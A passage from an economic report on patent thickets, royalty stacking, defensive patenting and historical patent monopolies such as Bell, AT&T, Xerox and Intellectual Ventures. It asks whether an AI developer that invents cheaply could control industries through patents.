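| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
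| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Nine owners together charge 0.9, while a single owner charges 0.5, sells five times as many units and earns almost three times as much. The nine do worse because each ignores the sales that the other eight lose because of its royalty. Economists call this royalty stacking. Owners can avoid it without merging by forming a patent pool, which licenses all their patents together at one price.

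The number of owners matters here, not the number of patents. If a developer bought five of the nine patents and four other firms kept one each, the developer would earn the same as each of the other four. This assumes that every patent is valid and essential, which is rarely true. But counting patents can still mislead, since someone with one essential patent can hold up a developer with ten thousand.

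### When one firm owns the thicket

If one developer owned all nine patents and made nothing itself, manufacturers and their customers would be better off than with nine separate owners. But a developer that also sells the product could refuse to license the patents to anyone.

In this simple model, the developer gains nothing by refusing to license its patents. It earns 0.25 if it licenses everyone at 0.5, and 0.25 if it is the only seller and charges 0.5. If rivals could make the product better or more cheaply, it would earn more by licensing them. The reason to refuse has to come from outside the model. A rival that pays royalties keeps its engineers and customers, and may release a product in a few years that the patents don't cover. For a developer that expects to lose its technical lead, that risk could easily outweigh the royalties.

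American patent owners have a lot of freedom to refuse. Shapiro reports that the Federal Circuit ruled in 2000 that a company's own decision not to license a patent could never by itself violate antitrust law. Another appeals court had ruled against Kodak in 1997 for refusing to sell patented parts to independent repair firms. (Shapiro had testified for Kodak.)

Common ownership also helps weak patents survive. Choi and Gerlach (2015), in *Patent pools, litigation, and innovation*, show that a pool of complementary patents can discourage challenges because a licensee has to challenge the whole package or pay for it, and can no longer pick out the weak patents. The same logic applies to a single owner. If ten patents each have a 30% chance of surviving in court, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 97%. One surviving patent is enough to block a rival's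 product if the product can't work without the patented invention. The rival would also have to pay for ten challenges.

### How a portfolio discourages product development

A rival that knew about every relevant patent in advance could often design around them, but Shapiro argues that timing frequently makes this impossible. A manufacturer may already have built its factory when the patent office grants a patent that covers the product. The patent's owner can then demand far more than the invention was worth at the design stage, because the manufacturer would have to stop production to remove the invention. This is called hold-up, and it can happen even if the manufacturer copied nothing.

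*A Theory of Patent Portfolios* (Choi and Gerlach, 2013) models how patent portfolios affect a rival's decision to develop a product. Two firms invest in development, and either may fail. The field is so crowded with patents that neither firm can be sure of avoiding the other's. The stronger a firm's portfolio, the more likely a court is to find that its rival infringed. A firm that wins in court gets an injunction.

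Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, each of two competitors would earn 30, and a lawsuit costs each side 5. There is a 60% chance that the rival's product infringes a patent in the developer's portfolio, and the rival has no patents.

- If only the rival succeeds, the developer can threaten to sue. Winning would let it demand half the monopoly profit, so the rival settles for 60% of 50. It pays 30 and keeps 70.
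- If both succeed, the developer sues, because it would rather have the whole market than a payment. The rival has a 40% chance of keeping its profit of 30 and pays 5 in costs, which leaves it with 7 on average.

Without the developer's patents, the rival would have earned 100 in the first case and 30 in the second. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, the patents cut the expected value of a successful product from 65 to 38.5, or by about 41%. The rival therefore has less reason to develop one.

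The published version, Choi and Gerlach (2017), concludes that a larger patent portfolio reduces rivals' incentives to innovate but may not increase the owner's. One reason is that a firm with strong patents can earn money from someone else's product without making its own. So a developer that relied on its portfolio might let its technical lead shrink faster.

If the rival has patents too, it can sue back. With the numbers above, two firms with 60% portfolios would still go to court, since either might win the whole market. At 90% each, both products would very probably infringe, and the likely result would be a draw. The expected gain from suing would be 3.6, less than the cost of 5, so neither firm would sue. Choi and Gerlach call this "patent peace". It requires fairly weak competition and portfolios that are either both weak or both strong and similar in size.

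De Rassenfosse and colleagues apply this model to the owners of invention machines. It fits in one respect, because a firm that invents sooner and more cheaply than everyone else will probably hold far more patents than its rivals. But the model includes only two firms, and it assumes that winning a case brings an injunction, which US courts have not granted automatically since 2006. In some versions with fierce competition, both firms invest more when patents are uncertain, because each hopes to win a monopoly in court.

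### Cross-licences and who gets them

Large firms usually deal with a thicket by signing cross-licences. Shapiro, who had worked for Intel, reports that broad cross-licences were the norm among microprocessor companies. Intel and IBM each licensed most of their patents to the other, typically including those they would receive over the following years. Such agreements often involved no per-chip royalty, though the firm with the weaker portfolio might pay upfront. The US patent office granted nearly 5,000 microprocessor patents in 1998 alone, and cross-licences let each firm design products without checking thousands of patents.

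*A Simple Theory of Defensive Patenting* (Chiou, 2006) finds that when litigation is costly, two firms with equally strong patent portfolios deter each other from suing. Each saves on licence payments and can invest in products without worrying that the other will sue.

A newcomer with few patents has little to offer in such a deal. By the counts available, OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly this position today, while Google is not. But a rich company can buy patents. According to Choi and Gerlach, Google lost an auction for the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel's roughly 6,000 patents, which sold for $4.5 billion, and then bought Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion, mainly for its more than 17,000 wireless patents. The Nortel patents cost about $750,000 each, whereas a US patent costs about $33,000 to obtain and maintain. A rival with a good model might therefore build a defensive portfolio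 far more cheaply, as long as its patents covered something the leader sold.

Defensive patents are useless against a firm that sells nothing, such as one that only asserts patents, but they could work against an AI developer, which sells a large and complicated product. If OpenAI sued a drug company over a molecule, the drug company could look for a patent that ChatGPT infringes. Few drug companies own such patents now, but others could buy some.

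A leading developer can also deter rivals by withholding technology they depend on. When the workstation maker Intergraph sued Intel for patent infringement, Intel countersued and stopped giving Intergraph the confidential information it used to design machines around Intel's chips. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Intel in 1998. The settlement barred Intel from withholding what customers needed to build systems with its upcoming chips, but let it withhold trade secrets from a company that sought an injunction against its microprocessor business. An appeals court later found that Intel's treatment of Intergraph had not broken antitrust law. An AI developer could similarly threaten to cut off a challenger's access to its best models. That threat might matter more than any patent if the challenger depended on those models for its own research.

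### Why firms collect patents

Surveys and filing records suggest that firms think about patents this way. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing in 1994. In most industries, the laboratories emphasized patents less than secrecy or being first to market, but they still patented, and not only to prevent copying. About 82% said they patented new products partly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions. Many also wanted to avoid lawsuits or have patents to trade in negotiations.

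The semiconductor industry is the classic case of a patent thicket. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 95 US chip companies from 1979 to 1995 and interviewed people in the industry. Patents per dollar of research spending roughly doubled in the decade after 1982, when Congress created the Federal Circuit and patents became easier to enforce, even though these companies said patents did little to protect their inventions. As Choi and Gerlach summarise the explanation, large manufacturers were racing to build portfolios so that outside patent owners couldn't hold them up. Manufacturers were vulnerable because a chip factory costs a great deal and is worth very little if a court orders it to stop.

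In a later study of 67 chip companies, Ziedonis found that firms patented more aggressively than expected when the technology they relied on was split among many owners. This was especially true of firms that had invested heavily in factories.

These studies explain why portfolios grow, but they don't show that the portfolios kept anyone out. Hall and Ziedonis found that stronger patents also helped specialised chip designers enter the industry. A designer without a factory has to show its ideas to manufacturers, and a patent makes that safer. An AI developer's portfolio could similarly coexist with many small competitors, provided they could patent their own inventions.

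### Do thickets reduce entry?

The best evidence on entry comes from *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets* (Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz, 2015), which followed about 20,000 British firms between 2002 and 2009 and recorded when each first applied for a patent in any of 34 technology areas. About half applied for patents during the period, and the rest were similar firms that did not.

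One study measured the density of a thicket by counting groups of three firms in which each had patents that examiners had cited as obstacles to the other two firms' applications, then adjusting for the total number of patents in the area. An increase in density of one standard deviation was associated with a 20% lower rate of entry. Firms entered in only about 1.5% of the possible combinations of firm and technology, so this amounts to roughly three fewer entries per thousand combinations. The relationship was about as strong for large firms as for small ones.

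Overall, more firms entered technology areas where patents cited one another more densely, which Hall and colleagues use as a sign of complexity. This helps explain why people disagree about thickets. Fields with many overlapping patents often also have many opportunities, and a study that doesn't separate the two can easily miss the deterrent effect. The published version, Hall, von Graevenitz and Helmers (2021), reports the same pattern.

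The study doesn't settle the question for a single dominant developer. It counts a firm's first patent application as entry, but a firm can start selling a product without patenting anything. The firms were also not randomly assigned to thickets. More importantly, Hall and colleagues warn that their theoretical results may not hold when one firm has more than half the patents on a technological opportunity, and a developer with a long invention lead might reach that share.

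Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie studied entry into software markets and found, according to Hall and colleagues, that a 1% increase in existing patents was associated with 0.8% fewer firms entering with a product. At that rate, doubling the number of patents would cut entry by more than 40%, though the relationship may not hold for such a large change. Josh Lerner had earlier found, in a small sample of American biotechnology companies, that other firms' patents affected where a company first chose to patent.

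### Patents without products

A leader with many patents may never intend to use them. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023), in *Patents to Products*, studied this with retail scanner data on consumer goods in the United States from 2006 to 2015. They covered about 35,000 firms and matched each firm's patents to its product categories by using the text of patents and product descriptions.

On average, a 10% increase in a firm's patent filings preceded a 0.4% increase in its new products the next year. The link was weaker for large firms. The largest fifth of firms in a category introduced one new product for every seven they already sold, compared with one for every five among the smallest fifth, even though the large firms filed more patents. Market leaders also earned more revenue from their patents than their new products accounted for. When leaders filed more patents, their competitors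 introduced fewer products, but there was no such association for patents filed by smaller firms.

Argente and colleagues explain this with a model in which a new product takes sales from the leader's existing products, while a patent protects those sales. Large firms therefore have more reason to patent and less reason to launch new products. Sara Moreira, one of the economists, adds in Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026) that one more patent costs a large company almost nothing because it already employs the lawyers.

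The 2023 version estimates that about 62% of an average firm's patents, and 84% of those filed by the largest firms, deter competitors without leading to a product. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody checked them by inspecting individual patents. The same model implies that such patents slow creative destruction, the replacement of leading products by better ones, by only 2.5%. More than half of all new products came from firms that had never patented anything. The newest version, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), keeps the main pattern.

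Part of this may have other explanations. For example, a leader might file more patents just when a market is maturing and every firm is running out of new products. *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2025), which also matches patents to products by their text, finds that firms that use more of their patents in new products gain market share faster and are more profitable. This doesn't contradict Argente and colleagues, because an unused patent could still help a firm that already leads its market. But it suggests that most firms benefit much less from holding unused patents than from having new products.

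### What happens when the patent disappears

Comparing patented and unpatented technologies is misleading if firms mostly patent the valuable ones. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman reduced this problem by studying 1,357 patents that reached the Federal Circuit. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges are more willing than others to cancel a patent, so whether a patent is cancelled depends partly on chance, as in an experiment.

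Cancelling a patent led to about 50% more citations to it by later patents, which suggests that the patent had been holding back work that built on it. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from smaller firms building on patents owned by large firms. Of the studies here, this one most supports the worry about a large developer. But it covers only patents that were valuable enough to fight over on appeal, and a citation is only an indirect sign of a competing product.

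Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found a different result for gene patents. They compared human genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications, and also used the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others. Patented genes attracted more research, but they had already looked more valuable before they were patented. After accounting for this, Sampat and Williams found that the patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or on the development of products such as diagnostic tests.

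An earlier study by Williams makes this less reassuring. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and used contracts to restrict who could use or resell its data. Its advantage on any gene lasted at most two years, until the public project released the same sequence for free. Even so, Williams found that Celera's genes later received 20–30% less research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. Although Celera's restrictions were not patents, its short lead in a largely automated kind of discovery had effects that outlasted the lead. Those effects persisted because researchers had gone to work on other genes first, not because Celera kept control.

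### The case against worrying about thickets

Some economists and lawyers think the danger is exaggerated. Hall and colleagues cite David Teece and others for the view that thickets are a normal feature of fast-moving technologies with plenty of opportunities. Google's chief legal officer said that a smartphone might involve as many as 250,000 patent claims, yet many companies sell smartphones. Apple was involved in more than 150 intellectual property lawsuits in 2012, according to Choi and Gerlach. Samsung stayed in the smartphone business throughout its litigation with Apple, in which a jury awarded Apple $1.05 billion. A judge later cut the award by about $450 million and ordered a new trial on that part of the damages.

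Shapiro makes a similar point about chips, where companies cross-licensed many of their patents and innovation continued at an impressive rate. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued that many companies in such industries ignore patents until someone sues them. Searching thousands of patents is expensive, most owners never sue, and a company that knows about a patent risks higher damages for infringing it deliberately.

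Firms that got through a thicket are easier to see than firms that never tried. Samsung had a very large patent portfolio and could afford years of litigation, so its survival is weak evidence about a start-up's chances. Hall and colleagues' result suggests that some firms do stay away.

Ignoring patents may also become harder. Companies can do it now partly because patent owners can't check every product on the market against every claim they own. A developer with a strong model could do much of that checking automatically, at least for features visible in a product or its documentation. A rival could use the same kind of model to find relevant patents before it built anything, which would reduce hold-up, but it couldn't find applications that were still secret.

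### Chips, drugs and AI inventions

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of product. A complex product, such as a chip or a phone, combines many separately patentable inventions, but a discrete product, such as a drug, depends on a few. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that firms with complex products often used patents to force rivals into negotiations, while firms with discrete products used them to block substitutes.

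The developer can stop a rival's complex product with a single patent that the rival can't avoid. Suppose the product has 100 features, and each has an independent 1% chance of infringing such a patent. The chance that at least one infringes is 63%. But the developer's own complex product is exposed to other people's patents in the same way, so established firms usually trade licences, and firms without patents to trade tend to lose out.

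To stop a competing drug, the developer has to patent almost every alternative. Suppose it has patented 90% of the molecules that would work against a disease, and a rival's model finds ten working molecules at random. The chance that at least one is unpatented is 65%. The developer would have to patent 99% to bring that chance below 10%. The rival's odds are worse if the two models tend to find the same molecules. Firms have long tried to surround their best products with patents in this way, and cheaper invention lets them afford to cover more alternatives. *Amgen* makes it difficult to cover the rest with a few broad claims.

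This may be why Galasso and Schankerman found no blocking effect in drugs. A patent on one medicine stops generic copies but usually leaves rivals free to look for a different medicine. Their study measured later inventions, so it would not have detected the loss of competition from copies.

Most of the AI inventions laboratories have recently reported look discrete. GPT-6.2's binding proteins and redesigned nanobodies are separate molecules that a company could develop one at a time. A large portfolio of such inventions would probably give the developer many individual monopolies, with rivals selling substitutes for many of the products. Battery materials fall in between, because a finished battery combines an electrolyte, electrodes, additives and manufacturing steps that different firms may own. AI systems are clearly complex products, but most leading developers hold few patents on them.

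Patents on shared methods could matter more than patents on these products. GPT-5's recipe for cell-free synthesis made only one protein cheaper. If a developer patented a process that made nearly every protein drug much cheaper, each rival would need it, however different their molecules were. The developer could deny the process to a whole industry by refusing to license a handful of patents. Rivals could still use older methods, such as growing proteins in living cells, so the developer's power would depend on how much worse those methods were.

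## Has one firm ever held an industry through its patents?

Bell's telephone company and Xerox each controlled an American industry for a decade or more, mainly through patents. AT&T, Bell's successor, held far more patents by the 1950s. But its monopoly on telephone equipment survived after the government opened them to everyone, so something else must have been protecting it.

| | Bell, 1879–1894 | AT&T, up to 1956 | Xerox, 1960–1975 |
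|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Two basic ones | 7,820 | More than 2,000 |
| What they covered | Sending speech by electricity | Telephones and much of electronics | Plain-paper copying |
| How the firm kept rivals out | About 600 lawsuits | Mainly by buying its own equipment | Refusing licences and suing entrants |
| What ended the patents' power | Expiry | A 1956 settlement | New entrants from 1970 and a 1975 order |

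### Two patents on the telephone

Alexander Graham Bell received two US telephone patents. The first, granted in March 1876, mattered more because its fifth claim covered a method of sending "vocal or other sounds" with an electric current that varies in the same way as the sound wave. The second, granted in January 1877, covered the construction of his instrument.

*Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) shows that Bell's claim to transmitting speech owed much of its power to lawyers and judges. Bell wanted to base the first big lawsuit on his claims to the varying current itself, but his lawyer insisted on the speech claim. In 1881 a Boston judge ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art" and deserved the broadest claim the law allowed. Competitors therefore infringed even if they used the much better transmitters that Thomas Edison and others had invented since. Courts in other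 countries read the patent more narrowly.

Bell's most dangerous competitor was Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, which had overtaken Bell in New York and Chicago. Bell sued in 1878, and the two companies settled the next year. Western Union left the telephone business and gave Bell exclusive rights to its patents in that field. In return, it received 20% of Bell's telephone rental revenue for 17 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*. Bell had therefore partly bought its monopoly. Western Union was also facing competition in telegraphy and wanted to concentrate on that business, according to Beauchamp.

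Bell brought about 600 infringement suits. Federal judges respected one another's rulings, so after Bell won an important case in New York in 1884, courts in many other states soon ordered its competitors to stop infringing. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents in 1888 by four votes to three. The dissenters thought that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had invented the telephone first.

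The monopoly was very unpopular. Several state legislatures tried to regulate telephone prices, and the federal government sued to cancel the patent for fraud, but the patent ran for its full term. Subscribers in Rochester, New York, had no other telephone company to turn to. Nearly all of them gave up their telephones for 18 months rather than accept charges that rose with use, according to Nix and Gabel (1993) in *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition*.

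### What happened when Bell's patents expired

The two patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, and independent companies quickly entered the market. The country had 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894, and Bell operated 89% of them, according to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*. By the start of 1908 there were 6.1 million, and Bell's share had fallen to 50%.

Richard Gabel reports in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that the number of telephones grew by an average of 6.3% a year from 1885 to 1894, and by almost 48% in 1899. Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907.

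Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, denied that competition had caused the price cuts, pointing out that Bell's prices had fallen about as much in places where it had no competitor. Gabel replies that Bell hadn't made similar cuts under the patent monopoly, and asks what reason it would have had to do so. The threat of entry could also explain cuts in towns that no competitor had reached yet. Telephone technology was improving at the same time, so competition probably wasn't the only cause. But Sweden's experience somewhat supports Gabel's view. No patent stopped L. M. Ericsson from making telephones there, and by the 1890s Stockholm had more of them per person than any other city in the world, as the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, reports from Beauchamp's research.

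Bell had planned to extend its control with newer patents. Scientific American noted at the time that the company held other important ones with long terms left. The most valuable covered Emile Berliner's transmitter. Berliner had applied for the patent in 1877, but the patent office didn't grant it until November 1891, so it could have given Bell control of a key component until 1908.

The plan failed in court. The government sued to cancel the Berliner patent and won at first, in *United States v. American Bell Tel Co* (1894), but Bell eventually won. Bell then lost a suit against an independent manufacturer, *American Bell Tel. Co. v. National Tel. Mfg. Co* (1901), in which the judge held the patent invalid because Berliner had not yet made the claimed invention when he applied. Nix and Gabel say instead that the ruling upheld the patent but read it too narrowly to be of much use. On either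 account, Bell could no longer use the patent to keep others out. AT&T kept suing independents until 1907, when Vail persuaded its board that patent lawsuits couldn't control competition.

AT&T later regained most of the industry by means other than patents. It refused to connect many independent companies to its network, so people who wanted to reach everyone in town sometimes needed two telephones. It had also built the leading long-distance network. Under Vail it bought competitors, and the independents' share eventually fell to about 15%.

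Historians disagree about how to explain the second monopoly. An official quoted by Gabel argued in 1968 that competition in local telephone service had always been inefficient, which would make a single network the natural result. Gabel thinks nobody has shown that duplicating networks cost much. *The Telephone War*, a dissertation on the period, instead focuses on the companies' refusal to connect their networks. None of these explanations depends on patents. But the patents may have helped indirectly, by giving Bell about fourteen years to build in the richest city centres without much competition.

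### Bell Labs and the 1956 settlement

By 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, another AT&T subsidiary, which therefore made more than 90% of US telephone equipment. AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. The decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable royalty, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. IBM accepted compulsory licensing the same year, and RCA did in 1958.

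AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing, though with royalties, after the Attorney General asked for concessions that would do it "no real injury". This suggests AT&T valued its patents less than its ownership of Western Electric.

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. About 58% of the opened patents mainly concerned industries other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) could therefore compare what happened in telecommunications, which AT&T dominated, with what happened in many industries where it only supplied technology.

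They took 4,533 of the patents, all published before the lawsuit could have changed AT&T's behaviour. They matched these with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Then they counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group. Citations to both groups fell as the patents aged, but citations to Bell's fell less:

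| Average citations per patent per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.020 citations a year. Without the decree, Bell's patents would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year, so free licensing raised citations by about 17%. The treatment period starts in 1955 because companies could already anticipate the settlement.

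Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had usually charged licensees 1–6% of their net sales, and less if they could offer patents in return, which new firms mostly couldn't. Citations from General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access to Bell's patents, did not rise. This makes it less likely that Bell's technologies had simply become more popular.

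Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications. Competitors could now make telephones under Bell's patents without charge, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that a licence was "rather a useless thing" without a market to sell in. The government sued again in 1974 and broke up the Bell System in the early 1980s.

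In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The evidence that the increase lasted is weaker than the citation result. In the 2017 version, patenting rose by about 25% in narrow fields that contained a Bell patent, relative to similar fields that didn't. But the fields with Bell patents had seen much more patenting all along, and the gap had started to widen in 1953, before anyone could have expected free licences.

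Opening the patents doesn't seem to have destroyed AT&T's incentive to do research. Its patenting grew only slightly less than expected, and the staff of Bell Labs rose from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. But regulators let AT&T earn a return on its costs, so an ordinary company might have reacted differently.

### Xerox and the plain-paper copier

Xerox's copiers used xerography, a process that the physicist Chester Carlson invented in 1938. It forms an image with static electricity and dry powder. In 1959 Xerox introduced the 914, which could make a copy on ordinary paper within seconds, while other companies' machines needed specially coated paper.

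For ten years after 1960, Xerox and its affiliates were the world's only producers of plain-paper copiers, according to the court in *SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1978). Carlson's main patent on the copying process, granted in 1942, had expired in 1959 because US patents then lasted 17 years from grant. Xerox's control in the 1960s therefore depended on later patents.

*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) reports that Xerox had more than 2,000 patents by the early 1970s and refused to license them to any other maker of plain-paper copiers. Xerox sued IBM for infringement when IBM introduced a plain-paper copier in 1970, and sued Litton Industries for infringement in 1972. Both companies sold copiers anyway, but Xerox still had about 95% of plain-paper copier revenue in 1972.

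The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Xerox that year. According to *Industry structure investigations* (Goetz and Schwartz, 2011), the FTC accused the company of collecting patents so extensive, complex and obscure that they eliminated effective competition. It also objected to Xerox's pricing and to its practice of leasing machines with maintenance included instead of selling them.

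Xerox settled with the FTC in 1975 and had to license its copier patents worldwide, including new ones it received until 1981. Each licensee got its first three licences free and then paid at most 1.5% of its revenue. Xerox also had to drop its patent lawsuits, but it gave up only one of the pricing practices the FTC had wanted to ban.

More than a dozen companies entered the market in the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1977, prices fell by more than 30% and Xerox's share of net new copier placements fell from nearly 100% to under 20%. Mamrak cites these figures from the economist Timothy Bresnahan. They don't measure the effect of the order alone, since IBM and Litton had entered before it. Xerox's share of all machines in use would have fallen more slowly than its share of new placements.

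Bresnahan thought the FTC was right to concentrate on patents, because the pricing practices were "the fruits not the causes of monopoly power". Xerox then lost new customers quickly even though it kept most of its pricing practices, which seems to support his view. That probably wouldn't have happened if leasing and maintenance contracts had been the main barrier.

Mamrak tested the order's effect on innovation by comparing 2,210 narrow technology fields, which differed in the share of existing patents that Xerox had to license. After 1975, each additional percentage point of a field's patents that Xerox had to license was associated with 0.19 more patent applications a year from other firms. That adds up to about 160 extra applications a year, an increase of 1.4% in the affected fields. The statistical evidence is modest, since the standard error is about half the estimate, but citations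 to Xerox's licensed patents also rose.

Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh accounted for almost all of the increase. They made smaller, cheaper desktop copiers for customers Xerox had largely neglected. Mamrak found no clear effect on American companies, and among the Japanese ones, only established firms patented more. In Bell's case, small and new companies gained most. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) discusses Mamrak's newly published version of the study. It concludes that compulsory licensing works best when patents are the main barrier and other firms are ready to use them.

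Whether Xerox was a harmful patent monopoly depends partly on whether plain-paper copying was a separate market. Xerox argued in *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1979) that it was not, because offices could also use coated-paper copiers or offset printing. About 25 firms sold copiers of some kind in the United States in 1972. But prices fell sharply when other firms began to sell plain-paper machines, which suggests that coated paper had been a poor substitute.

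*US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), from the Washington policy institute ITIF, calls the settlement a "shakedown" and notes that Xerox's profit margin in 1968 was 11.1%, slightly below the American average. But a company with an ordinary margin on sales can still earn a high return on its capital, and Xerox's return on capital was the seventeenth highest in the country. ITIF has a better case on incentives. Xerox had spent more on developing the 914 than it earned in the whole of the 1950s, and it might not have taken that risk without patents.

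### Did any of them outlast both their key patents and the government?

No firm has ever held an industry through its patents. Bell tried and failed to replace its basic patents with Berliner's, and it lost half the market within fourteen years. AT&T's equipment monopoly lasted more than 25 years after the 1956 decree, but patents can't explain much of that, because the decree made its existing patents free and newer ones were available for a royalty.

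Xerox came closest. It kept its monopoly for about a decade after Carlson's main patent expired, by patenting improvements to a process that nobody else could yet match. Xerox's strategy is the best precedent for a developer that hopes to stay in control by continually adding patents. But Xerox's control weakened once IBM was willing to risk a lawsuit, and it collapsed within a few years of the FTC's order.

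Governments did not always act quickly or successfully against these monopolies. The suit to cancel Bell's first patent never succeeded, and the FTC acted against Xerox only after the company had gone a decade without direct competition. A patent monopoly can do a lot of harm and make its owner very rich even if it is temporary.

### How an AI developer would differ

Bell and Xerox each used their patents to control one industry, but an AI developer might patent inventions in medicine, batteries and manufacturing at once. AT&T's patents outside telecommunications are a closer comparison, because AT&T supplied technology to many industries without dominating them. Its licence terms appear to have held back small companies more than large ones. An AI developer's patents could similarly make it harder to start a company in many fields, even if the developer controlled none of them.

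To control an industry the way Bell did, the developer would need patents that covered every practical version of an important product. Bell did this with one claim to a whole method of communication, but under *Amgen* an American court would be much less likely to uphold such a broad claim today. Xerox's approach of holding many patents on one hard-to-replace process looks more achievable, and a much cheaper way of making protein drugs could be such a process.

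Automation would change how fast a firm could accumulate patents more than it would change the legal principle. At 10,000 patents a year, the developer could obtain as many patents as Xerox had in under three months, and as many as the 1956 decree covered in under ten months. Bell Labs had about 2,000 scientists and engineers in 1950, and AT&T filed for about 540 patents a year in that era, more than 70% of them from the Labs. The Labs therefore filed for very roughly one patent a year for every five researchers. At that rate, 10,000 patents a year would take about 50,000 researchers, more than almost any company could hire.

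Competitors would have the same technology, though. If Xerox's rivals had each owned a good invention model, one of them might have found another way to copy onto ordinary paper well before 1970, although that company would still have had to build and test the machine.

AT&T also had trouble keeping its knowledge in-house. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments in 1953, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to found his own semiconductor company in 1956. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited both these departures and AT&T's liberal licensing with helping to start Silicon Valley. An AI developer's researchers can also leave, but they can't legally take the model with them. If the model does most of the inventing, a departing scientist may know how an invention works without being able to produce the next one.

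## What do patent aggregators show about the power of a very large portfolio?

Patent aggregators make few or no products and collect patents to license them, sue over them or protect their members. The best known, Intellectual Ventures, has acquired more than 70,000 patents since 2000, according to its *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2024) against American Airlines. That is about nine times the number that the 1956 decree required AT&T to license. Intellectual Ventures' patents have covered fields from nanotechnology to online banking, so it is the closest existing test of what a developer could do with tens of thousands of patents across the economy.

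### Intellectual Ventures

Two former Microsoft executives, Nathan Myhrvold and Edward Jung, founded the company in 2000. Its early investors included Microsoft, Intel, Sony, Nokia, Apple, Google and eBay, and universities and foundations joined later. The company eventually raised almost $6 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Beware* (2018). Technology companies had an additional reason to invest, because investing also gave them access to the patents.

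Intellectual Ventures bought patents through shell companies and sometimes took years to record a purchase. A magazine identified 50 of these shells in 2006. After four years of research, Ewing and Feldman (2012) identified 1,276 in *The Giants Among Us*. They estimated that the company held 30,000 to 60,000 patents and applications worldwide by May 2011, which would have put it among the five largest patent owners in the United States after little more than five years of heavy buying. Managing IP's *Intellectual Ventures reveals list of its patents* reported that the company later published a list of more than 33,000 patents, about 82% of what it then owned.

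Some press reports put its average price at $40,000 a patent. A developer could obtain and maintain a US patent for about $33,000, so 70,000 would cost roughly $2.3 billion.

By July 2011 Intellectual Ventures had collected about $2 billion in licence fees. Verizon alone had paid $350 million for licences and a stake in one of the funds. But the company compared itself to a venture capital firm, and investors in such firms expect a return of about 20% a year. Ewing and Feldman calculated that Intellectual Ventures would need roughly $40 billion in revenue over ten years to provide that return, if it had invested all of the $5 billion it had reportedly raised by then.

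For its first decade, Intellectual Ventures left the lawsuits to others. It sold patents to more aggressive firms, which sued companies such as Kodak, Hewlett-Packard and Samsung. Ewing and Feldman call this "privateering", after the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade. A company that refused a licence might soon be sued by a firm it didn't know, and then receive another offer from Intellectual Ventures. Intellectual Ventures essentially denied selling patents for this purpose. In December 2010 it began suing in its own name, filing three large cases in one day.

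Intellectual Ventures' new lawsuits peaked at 39 in 2013 and fell to 17 in 2017, and Bloomberg Law found none in 2018 up to late September. The Supreme Court's *Alice* decision had made many software patents easy to defeat. In 2017 the company stopped buying patents on the secondary market, and Patently-O reports that this was an "investor driven decision". By May 2018 a third of the assets on its main fund's 2016 list were gone, according to Richardson Oliver's *Heads Up! 33% of Intellectual Ventures' Patent Portfolio is Gone* (2018). Most of the missing US patents had expired. Other patent assertion firms had bought 96% of those it sold, and Bloomberg Law reports that a dozen such buyers had filed 114 lawsuits since 2016.

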